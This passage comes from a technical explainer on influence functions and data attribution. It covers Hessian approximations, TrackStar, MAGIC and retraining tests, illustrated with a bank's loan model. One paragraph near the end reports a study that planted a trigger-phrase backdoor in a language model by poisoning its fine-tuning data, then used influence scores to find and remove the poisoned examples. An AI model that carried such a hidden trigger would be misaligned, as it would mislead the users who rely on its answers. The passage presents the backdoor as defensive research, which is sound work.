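4. Apply the chain rule to get the effect on the loss at a test case: dL(z_test)/dε = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).
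5. Multiply by −1/n to estimate the effect of deleting z.

The estimated change in the test loss is therefore

L(z_test, θ̂ without z) − L(z_test, θ̂) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

We can compute every term on the right from the trained model, without retraining it. The derivation assumes that training reached the minimum, that the loss has second derivatives, and that it curves upwards in every direction, because otherwise H may have no inverse. Neural networks usually violate these assumptions.

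The sign convention varies between papers. Koh and Liang report the effect of adding weight to an example, as in step 4, so a helpful example gets a negative score. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of removing the example, which has the opposite sign. The scores below follow the removal convention, so a positive score means that the example helped the prediction, because deleting it would raise the test loss. Most papers also drop the factor 1/n, which doesn't affect the ranking.

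A test loss requires a known outcome, which the bank lacks for a refused applicant. The same formula works for any smooth function of the parameters, so the bank can replace the gradient of the test loss with the gradient of the predicted default probability. A positive score then means that deleting the past loan would raise the applicant's estimated risk.

### What each factor contributes

The training gradient ∇L(z, θ̂) measures how strongly the example pulls on the parameters. In logistic regression, its size is proportional to the probability the model gives to the outcome that did not occur. If two past borrowers have identical applications and a predicted default probability of 0.02, but one repaid and the other defaulted, the defaulter's gradient is 0.98/0.02 = 49 times as large. Examples that the model predicts poorly can therefore dominate the influence scores, while those it predicts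 correctly with high confidence have little influence.

The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a movement of the parameters. Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other training examples. If the loss curves 100 times less sharply in one direction than in another, the same pull moves the parameters 100 times as far in the flatter direction. A bank with only a few self-employed borrowers has little data to determine the parameter that applies to them, so each of their records can move it a long way.

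The test gradient ∇L(z_test, θ̂) measures how sensitive the loss on this prediction is to that shift in the parameters. A past loan can shift some parameters considerably and still have an influence score of zero for this applicant if the applicant's prediction doesn't depend on those parameters.

### Four numbers

Consider a model with one parameter θ, which predicts the same number every time. Fit it to 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the squared error L(z, θ) = (z − θ)². The best value is the mean, 4. The Hessian is 2, and the gradient for the example 10 is 2(4 − 10) = −12. The estimated shift in θ from deleting 10 is

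(1/4) × (1/2) × (−12) = −1.5

The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true shift is −2. The estimate falls short because it uses the Hessian computed with the 10 still in the data. Deleting the 10 lowers the curvature by a quarter, from 2 to 1.5, which makes the shift larger. Using 1.5 in the formula gives exactly −2.

For a mean of n numbers, the estimated shift is (θ̂ − z)/n and the true shift is (θ̂ − z)/(n − 1), so the true shift is always n/(n − 1) times the estimate. That ratio is 4/3 here and would be 1.00002 with 50,000 past loans.

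The gap can matter even when the dataset is large. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) corrects the estimate by multiplying it by 1/(1 − h), where h is the example's leverage, a measure of how strongly the example determines the model's fit at its own input. For a mean, h is 1/n and the correction is exactly n/(n − 1). In linear regression without a penalty, the leverages add up to the number of parameters. With 200 parameters and 400 past loans, the average leverage is 0.5, and the true effect of a loan with that leverage is twice the estimate. The correction takes little extra computation for linear and logistic regression, since it needs only one more product with the inverse Hessian per example.

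When training includes a penalty on large parameters, the effect of deleting an example depends on whether the remaining losses are divided by n or by n − 1. Dividing by n gives the penalty slightly more weight relative to the data. This difference is of order 1/n, and one example's effect on the parameters can be just as small, so *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) has to track the difference explicitly.

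The estimate can be even less accurate when extended to a test loss. Suppose the test value is 3. The model predicts 4, so the test loss is 1 and its gradient is 2. The formula gives a change of 2 × (−1.5) = −3 for deleting the 10, which would bring the loss to −2, an impossible value for a squared error. Deleting the 10 actually moves the prediction from 4 to 2, which is just as far from 3, so the loss stays at 1. A linear approximation is unreliable when one example makes up a quarter of the data.

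The formula also covers corrections. If the 10 should have been a 2, we can remove weight from the wrong value and add the same weight to the right one:

−(1/4) × (1/2) × [2(4 − 2) − 2(4 − 10)] = −2

The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 2 is 2, as estimated. The estimate is exact this time because the number of examples, and therefore the Hessian, stays the same. A bank that finds an error in an old loan record could use this version to estimate how the error affected the applicant's score.

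### Why the most similar examples are not always the most influential

A simpler way to connect a prediction to training data is to look up the most similar examples. Koh and Liang compared the two approaches on a logistic regression model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. With labels y of +1 and −1, and p for the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, the influence score is

(1/n) · y · y_test · p · p_test · (x_testᵀ H⁻¹ x)

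The product of labels is +1 when the two images show the same digit, and the probabilities are positive. Without H⁻¹, the last factor would be x_testᵀ x, an ordinary measure of similarity, which can't be negative because pixel values aren't. Every training 7 would then appear to help the model recognize a test 7, and every training 1 would appear to hurt.

Including the inverse Hessian showed that many training 7s were harmful. Koh and Liang show one that the model treats as very different from the test image, although both are 7s. Training on it lowers the model's confidence that the test image is a 7.

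A two-pixel example shows how this can happen. Let the test 7 have pixel values (1, 0) and a training 7 have (0.3, 0.9), so their similarity is 0.3. Suppose the Hessian has 0.1 on its diagonal and 0.05 off it, because the two pixels are often lit together. Then H⁻¹x is (−2, 10). Fitting this training 7 raises the weight on the second pixel and lowers the weight on the first, which reduces the change in the model's predictions for other images. The test 7 has only the first pixel lit, so its score falls. In the formula, x_testᵀ H⁻¹ x is −2.

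How closely influence follows similarity also depends on the model. Koh and Liang trained two classifiers on 900 images of dogs and 900 of fish, and picked a test fish that both classified correctly. For a support vector machine that compares images pixel by pixel, the influential images were close to the test image in pixel values, and nearby fish mostly helped the prediction while nearby dogs mostly hurt it. For Google's Inception network with only its top layer retrained, pixel distance mattered much less, and some of the most helpful images were dogs. A nearest-neighbour search on pixels would return the same images for both models because it doesn't take the model into account.

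### Solving without the full Hessian

Computing and inverting H takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for n examples and p parameters. With a million parameters, p³ alone is 10¹⁸.

Computing s = H⁻¹ ∇L(z_test) first, and then taking the dot product of s with each training gradient, greatly reduces the computation. Explaining one refusal with 50,000 past loans then requires one difficult calculation, to find s, and 50,000 easy ones.

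That difficult calculation does not require writing out H. Multiplying H by a vector v gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. Software can compute this product for one example in about the time it takes to compute a gradient. Two methods build H⁻¹v out of such products:

- **Conjugate gradients** searches for the vector t that minimizes ½ tᵀHt − vᵀt. The slope of this expression is Ht − v, which is zero exactly when t = H⁻¹v. The search is exact after p steps and often close much sooner. However, every step goes through the whole training set, and the method needs a Hessian that curves upwards in every direction.
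- **Stochastic estimation**, by an algorithm called LiSSA, starts from r = v and repeatedly replaces r with v + r − Hr. If H were the single number 0.5 and v were 1, the values would be 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards 2, which is 1/0.5. Each step can estimate Hr from one random training example. This makes the steps cheap but the result noisy, so users average several runs. They must also scale the loss so that the sequence converges.

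Both methods must start again for each new prediction. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, note that LiSSA often needs thousands of steps, each of which takes at least as much computation as a gradient.

### Damping

A neural network's Hessian H often has directions with zero or negative curvature, which make its inverse undefined or meaningless. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction by replacing H with H + λI, where I is the identity matrix. This is equivalent to penalizing movement away from the trained parameters.

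Damping has the largest effect in the flattest directions. With λ = 0.01, the multiplier for a direction with curvature 1 hardly changes, but the multiplier for a direction with curvature 0.001 falls from 1,000 to about 91. In the two-pixel example, the loss is flattest in the direction where one weight rises as the other falls, and that trade-off made the training 7 harmful. The image's factor changes from −2 without damping to −1.25 with λ = 0.01, zero with λ = 0.05, and +0.4 with λ = 0.1, which makes the harmful image appear helpful.

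Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, note that λ is hard to tune without a known right answer, and that too small a value can make the scores much less accurate. Grosse and colleagues set λ for each layer to a tenth of that layer's average curvature. An auditor who receives influence scores should therefore ask for λ too, as they would for the baseline of a feature attribution.

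### Factored curvature: K-FAC and EK-FAC

For large networks, researchers replace the Hessian with a matrix that is easier to invert. The first replacement is usually the Gauss-Newton matrix, which comes from treating the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters near θ̂. This matrix never has negative curvature, but it leaves out the network's own curvature.

Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature, or K-FAC, simplifies this matrix further with two assumptions. It treats the layers as independent, so changing one layer's weights doesn't affect the best values for another's. Within a layer, it treats the incoming signals as independent of the gradients passed back from the output. Each layer's curvature then factors into two small matrices, one for the signals and one for the gradients. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the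 Hessian has a trillion entries. K-FAC needs only two matrices of a million entries each, and it can invert them separately.

Both assumptions lose information. Under the first, if the two weights in the pixel example were in different layers, K-FAC would set the 0.05 that connects them to zero, and the factor of −2 would become +3. The second leaves out patterns such as strong signals and large errors occurring on the same inputs.

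EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version of K-FAC, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one with another pass over the data. This corrects the curvature values, but not any errors in the directions.

In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested how these shortcuts affect the accuracy of influence estimates. They trained small networks on 1,797 digit images, retraining about 5,000 times for each setting. They measured accuracy with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs after retraining on subsets of the training data. The full Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix scored highest, followed by the Gauss-Newton matrix with layers treated as independent, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. The differences grew with network depth and shrank as training converged. In an eight-layer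 network, switching to the Gauss-Newton matrix caused 72% of the total drop in LDS after 10 passes through the data, but only 5% after 1,000.

The benefit of EK-FAC over K-FAC may be smaller in language models. When Sindlinger and colleagues searched for training sentences with particular grammatical patterns, 56.1% of the top ten results had the right pattern with EK-FAC and 55.9% with K-FAC. They decided that EK-FAC's correction was not worth the extra pass. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because retrieving sentences with the right pattern is a different test from predicting the result of retraining.

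Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. On smaller models, including one with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and far faster when they had several predictions to explain. They measured accuracy against a substitute for retraining that keeps the model close to its trained parameters. They considered that real retraining would take too much computation and that influence functions don't approximate it in such networks. They computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of the parameters, so they may have missed influence that passes through the attention layers.

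### Compressed gradients: TrackStar

Even when the curvature calculation is fast, computing the training gradients is expensive. Grosse and colleagues calculate that searching all of a language model's training text would cost as much as the original training, potentially millions of dollars, and that a naive method would repeat this search for every prediction. They tried two ways to reduce the cost. One kept only the 10,000 training passages that shared the most distinctive words with the prediction, which misses any influence from passages worded differently. The other compressed the test gradients so that hundreds fit in memory, then compared each training gradient with all of them before discarding it.

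Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compress the training gradients instead, so that they can store them and reuse them for any later prediction. Their method, TrackStar, turns each example into a short vector

g(z) = R^(−1/2) · P · ∇L(z, θ̂)/√V

The influence score is the dot product of two such vectors, one for the training example and one for the prediction, after scaling both to length 1. From right to left, the formula works as follows:

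- Dividing by √V, where V is the average squared gradient of each parameter, stops a few parameters with unusually large gradients from dominating.
- P is a random projection. It mixes billions of gradient entries into 65,536 numbers in a way that roughly preserves dot products.
- R records how the compressed gradients vary together, and stands in for the Hessian. Each of the two vectors contributes R^(−1/2), so their dot product contains R⁻¹.

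Chang and colleagues applied this to a model with 8 billion parameters and a training set of 365 million passages. The compressed gradients contain about 24 trillion numbers, compared with roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ for the full gradients.

TrackStar's compression introduces small errors, and its scaling discards the size of each passage's effect. Scaling gradients to length 1 stops passages with huge gradients from topping every list, but it makes the score a cosine between −1 and 1 rather than an estimate of the change in loss. A badly mispredicted example no longer scores higher because of its large effect on the parameters. Very short passages can also rank too high. Sindlinger and colleagues, who scale all their scores this way, think this is why fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." ranked among the most influential for factual questions.

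R also depends partly on the researcher's choices. Chang and colleagues estimate it from a mixture of training examples and test questions, and give the questions 90% or 99% of the weight. Without this, the top results mostly resembled the question template in wording. The ranking for one question therefore depends on which other questions the researcher included.

### Gradient similarity

The method that needs the least computation drops the Hessian and takes the dot product of the training gradient and the test gradient. TracIn, a related method, adds up these dot products over several checkpoints during training, weighting each by the training step size. The sum estimates how much training on each example reduced the test loss.

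Without the Hessian, the calculation ignores how strongly the other training examples resist a change to the parameters. In the two-pixel example, the factor returns to +0.3, the plain similarity of the images. Very heavy damping produces the same ranking, because a large enough λ outweighs the differences in curvature between directions.

This seems to matter in practice. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three methods on language models, and gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. K-FAC did best on grammatical patterns and TrackStar on facts. Grosse and colleagues found that the passages that gradient dot products ranked highest had no noticeable connection to the model's output, whereas those that EK-FAC ranked highest clearly shared words with it.

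### Koh and Liang's comparison with retraining

Koh and Liang found in 2017 that their estimates closely matched actual retraining for a logistic regression model with 7,840 parameters, trained on 55,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. That model satisfies the assumptions of the derivation, and they computed H⁻¹v accurately with conjugate gradients. Stochastic estimation also worked well with ten runs of 5,000 steps, which used fewer samples in total than there were images.

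They then tested the method on a model that breaks its assumptions, a convolutional neural network that had not converged after 500,000 training steps. The model's Hessian had negative curvature, so they used damping with λ = 0.01. For the 100 most influential training images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in the test loss was 0.86.

The third test used a support vector machine, whose loss has a sharp corner where the second derivative does not exist. The plain formula greatly overestimated the effects. Influence computed with a slightly rounded version of the loss had a correlation of 0.95 with the effects of actual retraining.

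The correlation of 0.86 for the neural network is weaker evidence than it appears. The network had only 2,616 parameters, and Koh and Liang used a tenth of the training images to reduce computation. They also retrained it for 30,000 steps from its existing parameters instead of random ones. This keeps the new model near the old one, where a local approximation is most likely to be accurate. Grosse and colleagues cite several later studies that found influence functions inaccurate for modern neural networks.

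## Do influence scores predict what retraining would do?

Influence scores accurately predict the effect of retraining for logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters. For deep networks, their accuracy depends on the method and on what counts as retraining. Koh and Liang got good results with a very small network, but this left open whether the scores match retraining in larger ones. If the scores don't match, a bank that uses them to name the past loans behind a refusal may name loans whose deletion would not have changed the decision.

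### Three assumptions that deep networks break

Deep networks usually break three assumptions behind the influence formula: that the training loss has a single minimum, that the Hessian has an inverse, and that training has reached the minimum.

A large network can fit its training data equally well with many different parameters, so where training ends depends on where it starts. Suppose the bank uses a small linear model trained on squared error with no penalty, and one parameter, which starts at 0, applies only to self-employed people. Only one past borrower was self-employed, and training raises the parameter to 2, which fits that record exactly. If the bank deletes the record and retrains from scratch, the parameter stays at 0 because no remaining record affects it, so a self-employed applicant's score falls by 2. If the bank instead continues from the trained model without the record,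 the parameter stays at 2 and the score doesn't change. The influence score is also zero, because a record that the model fits exactly has a gradient of zero.

Damping can make the Hessian invertible, but it does not help when developers stop training early to save computation or avoid overfitting. In that case, more training would change the predictions even if nobody deleted any training examples.

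### The fragility experiments

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, started with small networks trained on measurements of iris flowers. They could compute the Hessian of these networks exactly, so approximation errors cannot explain the results. They compared influence scores with the effects of retraining using the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. In another test, widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

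They then used Koh and Liang's small convolutional network. With weight decay, the correlation for the 100 most influential training images ranged from 0.38 to 0.92, depending on the test image. It was much lower for training images with middling scores, so testing only the most influential ones, as Koh and Liang did, makes the method look more accurate than it is overall.

Influence scores mostly predicted the effects of retraining less well in larger networks. For the MNIST test image with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.87 in the small network and 0.22 in ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network. Weight decay did not always improve the correlation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the correlation for an 18-layer ResNet was 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without.

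On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15, but retraining was an unreliable standard. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more passes through the data without deleting any images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. Changes of that size can easily hide the effect of deleting a single image.

### Was the retraining test sound?

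Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. They attribute the earlier result to a lack of repetition and statistical testing. However, they retrained only the last layer and computed influence only for it. With the other layers frozen, the last layer is much like a logistic regression, so this was an easier test than retraining the whole network.

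They also object to the rank correlation. In one of their examples, two sets of estimates both had a correlation of about 0.85 with the true changes, but only one set matched the pattern of their sizes. Estimates can therefore be poor even when their rank correlation is high. This example does little to explain the low correlations that Basu and colleagues found.

Their objection to the retraining procedure is stronger. Like Koh and Liang, both teams started retraining from the trained model instead of from scratch. Basu and colleagues had found that both starting points gave similar parameters and correlations. But Epifano and colleagues saw the test loss jump sharply during retraining on MNIST, which suggests that the network had left its original minimum and moved somewhere a local approximation cannot predict.

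Their own correlations still fell steeply in larger networks. They conclude that the tests are too flawed to show that influence functions are inaccurate, but if so, the tests cannot show that the functions are accurate either.

### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the difference between influence estimates and retraining from scratch into five parts. They started with full retraining and changed one thing at a time until they reached the influence estimate. The numbers below show how far, on average, each change moved the network's outputs on the training data.

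| Part | What changes | ResNet-20 on MNIST | Two-layer transformer on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining starts from the trained model | 4.43 | 57.9 |
| Proximity gap | Damping holds the parameters near their trained values | 4.06 | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence gap | A penalty on changed predictions replaces the training loss | 4.94 | 61.7 |
| Linearization error | A linear approximation replaces the actual optimization | 0.001 | 5.0 |
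| Solver error | LiSSA approximates the inverse Hessian | 0.002 | 3.3 |

All five were zero to three decimal places for logistic regression. In the neural networks, most of the difference came from the first three, which Bae and colleagues call gaps rather than errors because they reflect a different target. They named that target the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If θₛ is the trained model's parameters, whether or not training has converged, the PBRF gives the parameters that minimize

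(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(f(xᵢ, θ), f(xᵢ, θₛ)) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

The first term penalizes changes to the model's predictions on the training data. The second rewards a higher loss on the example z, and setting ε to 1/n corresponds to deleting it. The third is the damping penalty. Each Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, the amount by which the loss at a new prediction y exceeds its linear approximation from the old prediction yₛ:

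Dᵢ(y, yₛ) = Lᵢ(y) − Lᵢ(yₛ) − ∇Lᵢ(yₛ)ᵀ(y − yₛ)

For squared error this is (y − yₛ)², which does not include the true outcome, so minimizing it does not train the model further on the remaining data.

Suppose we stop training the earlier one-parameter model for the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 when θ is 5 instead of 4, and then delete the 10. Training to convergence without it moves θ to 2, a change of −3, but θ would have fallen by 1 even with all the data. With λ = 0, the PBRF minimizes (θ − 5)² − (θ − 10)²/4, which gives θ = 3.33, a change of −1.67. The influence formula gives a change of −1.25. The difference between −1.25 and −1.67 is linearization error, and the difference between −1.67 and −3 is the non-convergence gap.

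Bae and colleagues then deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, from networks trained on MNIST. They compared the influence estimates with three reference values for the change in test loss:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
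| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

These are rank correlations over only 20 deletions, so each is imprecise, but the pattern is clear. The match with the PBRF is close partly because Bae and colleagues constructed it so that the damped influence function would be its linear approximation. The match shows that the linear approximation and the solver work well, but not that deleting a high-scoring example and retraining would change the prediction.

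Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. It is less useful to an applicant who wants to know whether a faulty loan record led to their refusal, because that depends on what a model trained without the record would have predicted.

The settings also affect the five parts differently. More damping reduces the linearization and solver errors but widens the proximity gap. Longer training narrows the non-convergence gap, and weight decay reduces the overall difference. Bae and colleagues, unlike Basu and colleagues, found no strong effect of depth.

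### Three choices behind every score

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, extend this argument to all influence methods. They point out that a score has a definite meaning only for a given behaviour to measure, change to the data, and training process that turns the changed data into a new model. Two methods that differ in any of these can rank examples differently even if both are exact.

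To show this without approximation error, they trained a logistic regression model on FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing. A penalty on large parameters gave the loss a single minimum, so they could compute each quantity accurately. They changed one choice at a time and measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

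| Choice | Comparison | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss or hard margin (the lead over the strongest rival class) | 0.75 |
| Behaviour | Loss or logit (the raw score for a class) | 0.41 |
| Data | Deletion or a tiny extra weight (0.00001) | 0.98 |
| Data | Deletion or a large extra weight (0.1) | 0.77 |
| Training process | One gradient step or five | 0.96 |
| Training process | One gradient step or the inverse-Hessian response | 0.04 |

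A τ of 0.04 means that two rankings agree on the order of only 52% of pairs. So gradient similarity, which corresponds to one training step, and influence functions, which correspond to full re-optimization, can give almost unrelated rankings of the same data for the same model.

The choice between two measures of behaviour doesn't affect the exact ranking if one measure always rises when the other does. The bank's model has only two outcomes, so it doesn't matter whether the bank measures the applicant's default probability or its log-odds. But with ten classes, the logit for one class can rise while its probability falls, if the other logits rise more.

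The best behaviour to measure also depends on the method. Li and colleagues mislabelled a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, then removed the tenth of the data that each method ranked as most harmful and retrained. With TracIn, test accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points when they measured the logit and by 1.1 when they measured the loss. With LiSSA, measuring the hard margin worked best and raised accuracy by 2.2 points.

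### The linear datamodeling score

Many recent studies delete groups of examples instead of single ones, because the larger effects are easier to measure. The usual metric is the LDS, which researchers compute in four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each leaving out the same share, such as 1%.
2. Retrain the model on each subset and record its output for one test case.
3. Predict each output by adding up the influence scores of the examples left out.
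4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, and average it over test cases.

A method that overestimates every effect tenfold can still have an LDS of 1, because the LDS depends only on the order of the predictions. The LDS is also only indirect evidence about a single record, because each prediction is the sum of many scores (500 if the bank leaves out 1% of its 50,000 past loans).

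### MAGIC: differentiating through training

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) drops the assumption that training ends at a minimum. It treats the whole training run as one calculation that turns data weights into a prediction, and differentiates that calculation exactly.

In the four-number example, θ starts at 0 and each training step moves it halfway to the mean, so it goes from 0 to 2 to 3. In the first step, slightly raising the weight on the 10 would raise θ at a rate of 1.25. The second step halves that effect and adds 1, for a total rate of 1.625. MAGIC therefore predicts that deleting the 10 would lower θ from 3 to about 1.38. Actually training for two steps without the 10 gives 1.22. The prediction is slightly off because MAGIC still extrapolates linearly from a small change in weight to a full deletion. With many more steps, the rate settles at 1.5, which matches the Hessian formula.

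MAGIC works backwards from the prediction through every training step, adding up each example's contribution. Storing every intermediate version of a large model would take too much memory, so an algorithm called REPLAY stores a few and recomputes the rest as needed.

Ilyas and Engstrom also fix the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. If each retraining run used a new seed, its output f would vary even on the same data. The expected squared error of any prediction f̂ would then be

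(f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f)

A better attribution method can reduce only the first term. Fixing the seed makes the second term zero, so the scores describe how this particular model would have turned out with different data.

MAGIC's LDS was close to 1 when small parts of the training data were removed. With 1% removed, it was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned to follow instructions. The baselines, EK-FAC and another gradient-based method, TRAK, stayed below 0.4 and were no better than chance on Gemma-2B. MAGIC also predicted the size of the losses, whereas the baselines' predictions were not of the right order of magnitude. Part of this advantage comes from the fixed seed, because the baselines don't follow the particular training run that the test repeats.

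Each prediction requires its own backward pass through training, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For the CIFAR-10 model, this took 15 minutes on one GPU, far less time than the baselines took for a single prediction. But explaining 500 refusals would take as much computation as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs, while the baselines' computation hardly grows with the number of predictions.

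MAGIC also requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data weights. Many standard procedures do not, and finding a smooth variant can take work. Attribution can instead begin a few hundred steps into training, but the scores then leave out the influence of the earliest data.

### Sharing backward passes between predictions

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic et al., 2026) reduces the computation by measuring several predictions at once. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so one backward pass can measure any weighted sum of predictions. The method uses a limited number of these sums to estimate the scores for every prediction.

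They developed two ways to choose the mixtures. MAGE minimizes the total squared error in the scores, so predictions with large scores dominate. SPELL gives every prediction equal weight, which suits the LDS better. They tested both on 500 predictions with 1% of the training data removed:

| Method | Backward passes | LDS, ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | LDS, language model on TinyStories |
|---|---|---|---|
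| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| MAGE | 50 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

SPELL was the best of the low-compute methods compared, but cutting the backward passes by 90% lost more than half of MAGIC's LDS. An auditor with one disputed refusal would do better to run a full backward pass for it.

### Bayesian influence functions

Bayesian influence functions avoid both the inverse Hessian and the training path. They replace the single trained model with a probability distribution over parameters, in which parameters with a lower training loss are more likely:

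p(θ) ∝ exp(−β Σ wᵢ L(zᵢ, θ))

Here wᵢ is the weight of example i, normally 1, and β controls how tightly the distribution concentrates around low losses. Raising wⱼ makes parameters that fit example j more likely, which shifts the average prediction at the rate

dE[f(x, θ)]/dwⱼ = −β Cov(f(x, θ), L(zⱼ, θ))

To estimate the influence of example j on a prediction, one samples many sets of parameters, records the prediction and the loss on example j for each, and computes the covariance between the two. If the prediction tends to be high when the loss on that example is low, the example pushes the prediction up.

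For the four numbers, the distribution is a bell curve centred on 4 with variance 1/(8β). The covariance between θ and the loss on the 10 is −12 times that variance, so the rate is 1.5, which matches the Hessian formula. The two methods can give different rates for a deep network, because the covariance also reflects how the loss behaves away from the trained parameters.

Flat directions no longer require dividing by zero, but samples can drift far from the trained model along them. A penalty on distance from the trained model prevents this and plays a role similar to damping. The scores then depend on the strength of that penalty, on β and on how well the samples cover the distribution. The scores also describe the average of many possible models, so a retraining test with one fixed seed is not a natural standard for them.

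### Longer training runs

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on language models that learned arithmetic from scratch, and found that its accuracy depends heavily on how long the attributed part of training is. In a model with 86 million parameters, the gradient that MAGIC passes backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Capping the gradient kept the scores finite, but the LDS was 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another, neither distinguishable from chance.

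MAGIC worked much better over short stretches of training. Each test started from a saved checkpoint of a model with 152 million parameters and covered only the next 100 steps. MAGIC's LDS ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 across four such windows, while comparing gradients at a single checkpoint gave an LDS near zero on the same tests. But a short window gives no information about data the model saw earlier, which may be the data an auditor wants to know about.

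The LDS also depended on the training recipe. In the smaller model, most windows with 512 rows of text per step had an LDS of 0.90 to 0.99. The LDS fell to −0.08 in a window of 400 steps and to 0.08 with 64 rows per step. Lee and colleagues changed the batch size and the number of steps together, so they can't say which caused the drop. They also adjusted the optimizer to try to stabilize the full run, but the strongest adjustment stopped the model from learning arithmetic.

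These failures are compatible with the near-perfect results of Ilyas and Engstrom, who fine-tuned existing language models. An auditor needs to retrain on at least some subsets of the training data before assuming that MAGIC works on a new training run.

### Different random seeds

Even accurate scores may apply to only one training run. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers. Rank correlations between runs ranged from −0.01 to 0.09, so a block's rank in one run barely predicted its rank in another.

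The bank should keep the original seed to learn how a past loan affected the model that refused the applicant, but average over many seeds to learn whether that loan tends to produce refusals under its training procedure. Ilyas and Engstrom note that averaging accurate single-model scores gives accurate scores for the procedure, but each additional seed requires more computation.

Patterns across types of data were more stable. Lee and colleagues' training data included worked examples, simple arithmetic facts, verbal procedures and code. In run after run, worked examples and arithmetic facts were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

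### Removing groups of examples

Adding up individual scores assumes that each example's effect doesn't depend on which others are present. Suppose the bank had two self-employed past borrowers with identical records instead of one. Deleting either record alone has no effect, because the other keeps the parameter at 2. Deleting both and retraining from scratch leaves it at 0, which lowers a self-employed applicant's score by 2. Adding the two leave-one-out effects would predict no change, even if each were estimated perfectly.

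The linear approximation also gets worse as more data are removed, but the rate varies. When Chen and colleagues removed 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data instead of 1%, MAGIC's LDS fell from 0.91 to 0.78. For the language model they fine-tuned on TinyStories, it stayed above 0.99.

A whole category of data can matter far more than you would expect from its average score. In Lee and colleagues' models, the scores for worked examples averaged close to zero because helpful and harmful blocks largely cancelled out. But when they removed all the worked examples from a later stage of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of random data. Some of this effect may come from format, since the worked examples looked like the test problems.

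Influence scores can still pick out a group of examples that together produce a behavior. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3-8B, on data in which a tenth of the examples taught it to answer wrongly when a trigger phrase appeared in certain contexts. The trigger worked 80.9% of the time. They then removed the tenth of the data that TracIn ranked as most influential on the logit of the wrong answer, and retrained. The trigger's success rate fell to 5.3%, close to the 5.0% they got by removing exactly the poisoned examples. Three other gradient-based methods found few of the poisoned examples, and removing the examples they ranked highest left the success rate near its original level.

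## Do influence scores find the relevant training text for language models?

Influence scores often find training passages on the same subject as a language model's output, but in one large comparison they were much worse than keyword search at finding passages that state the answer. That comparison doesn't settle how good the scores are, because a passage can be relevant to an output without being causally responsible for it. A passage is relevant if its content bears on the output, for example by stating the same fact, and causally responsible if the output would have been different without it. If a model completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", a passage stating that fact is relevant, but deleting it would not change the output if 10,000 other passages also state it.

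### Why researchers rarely retrain

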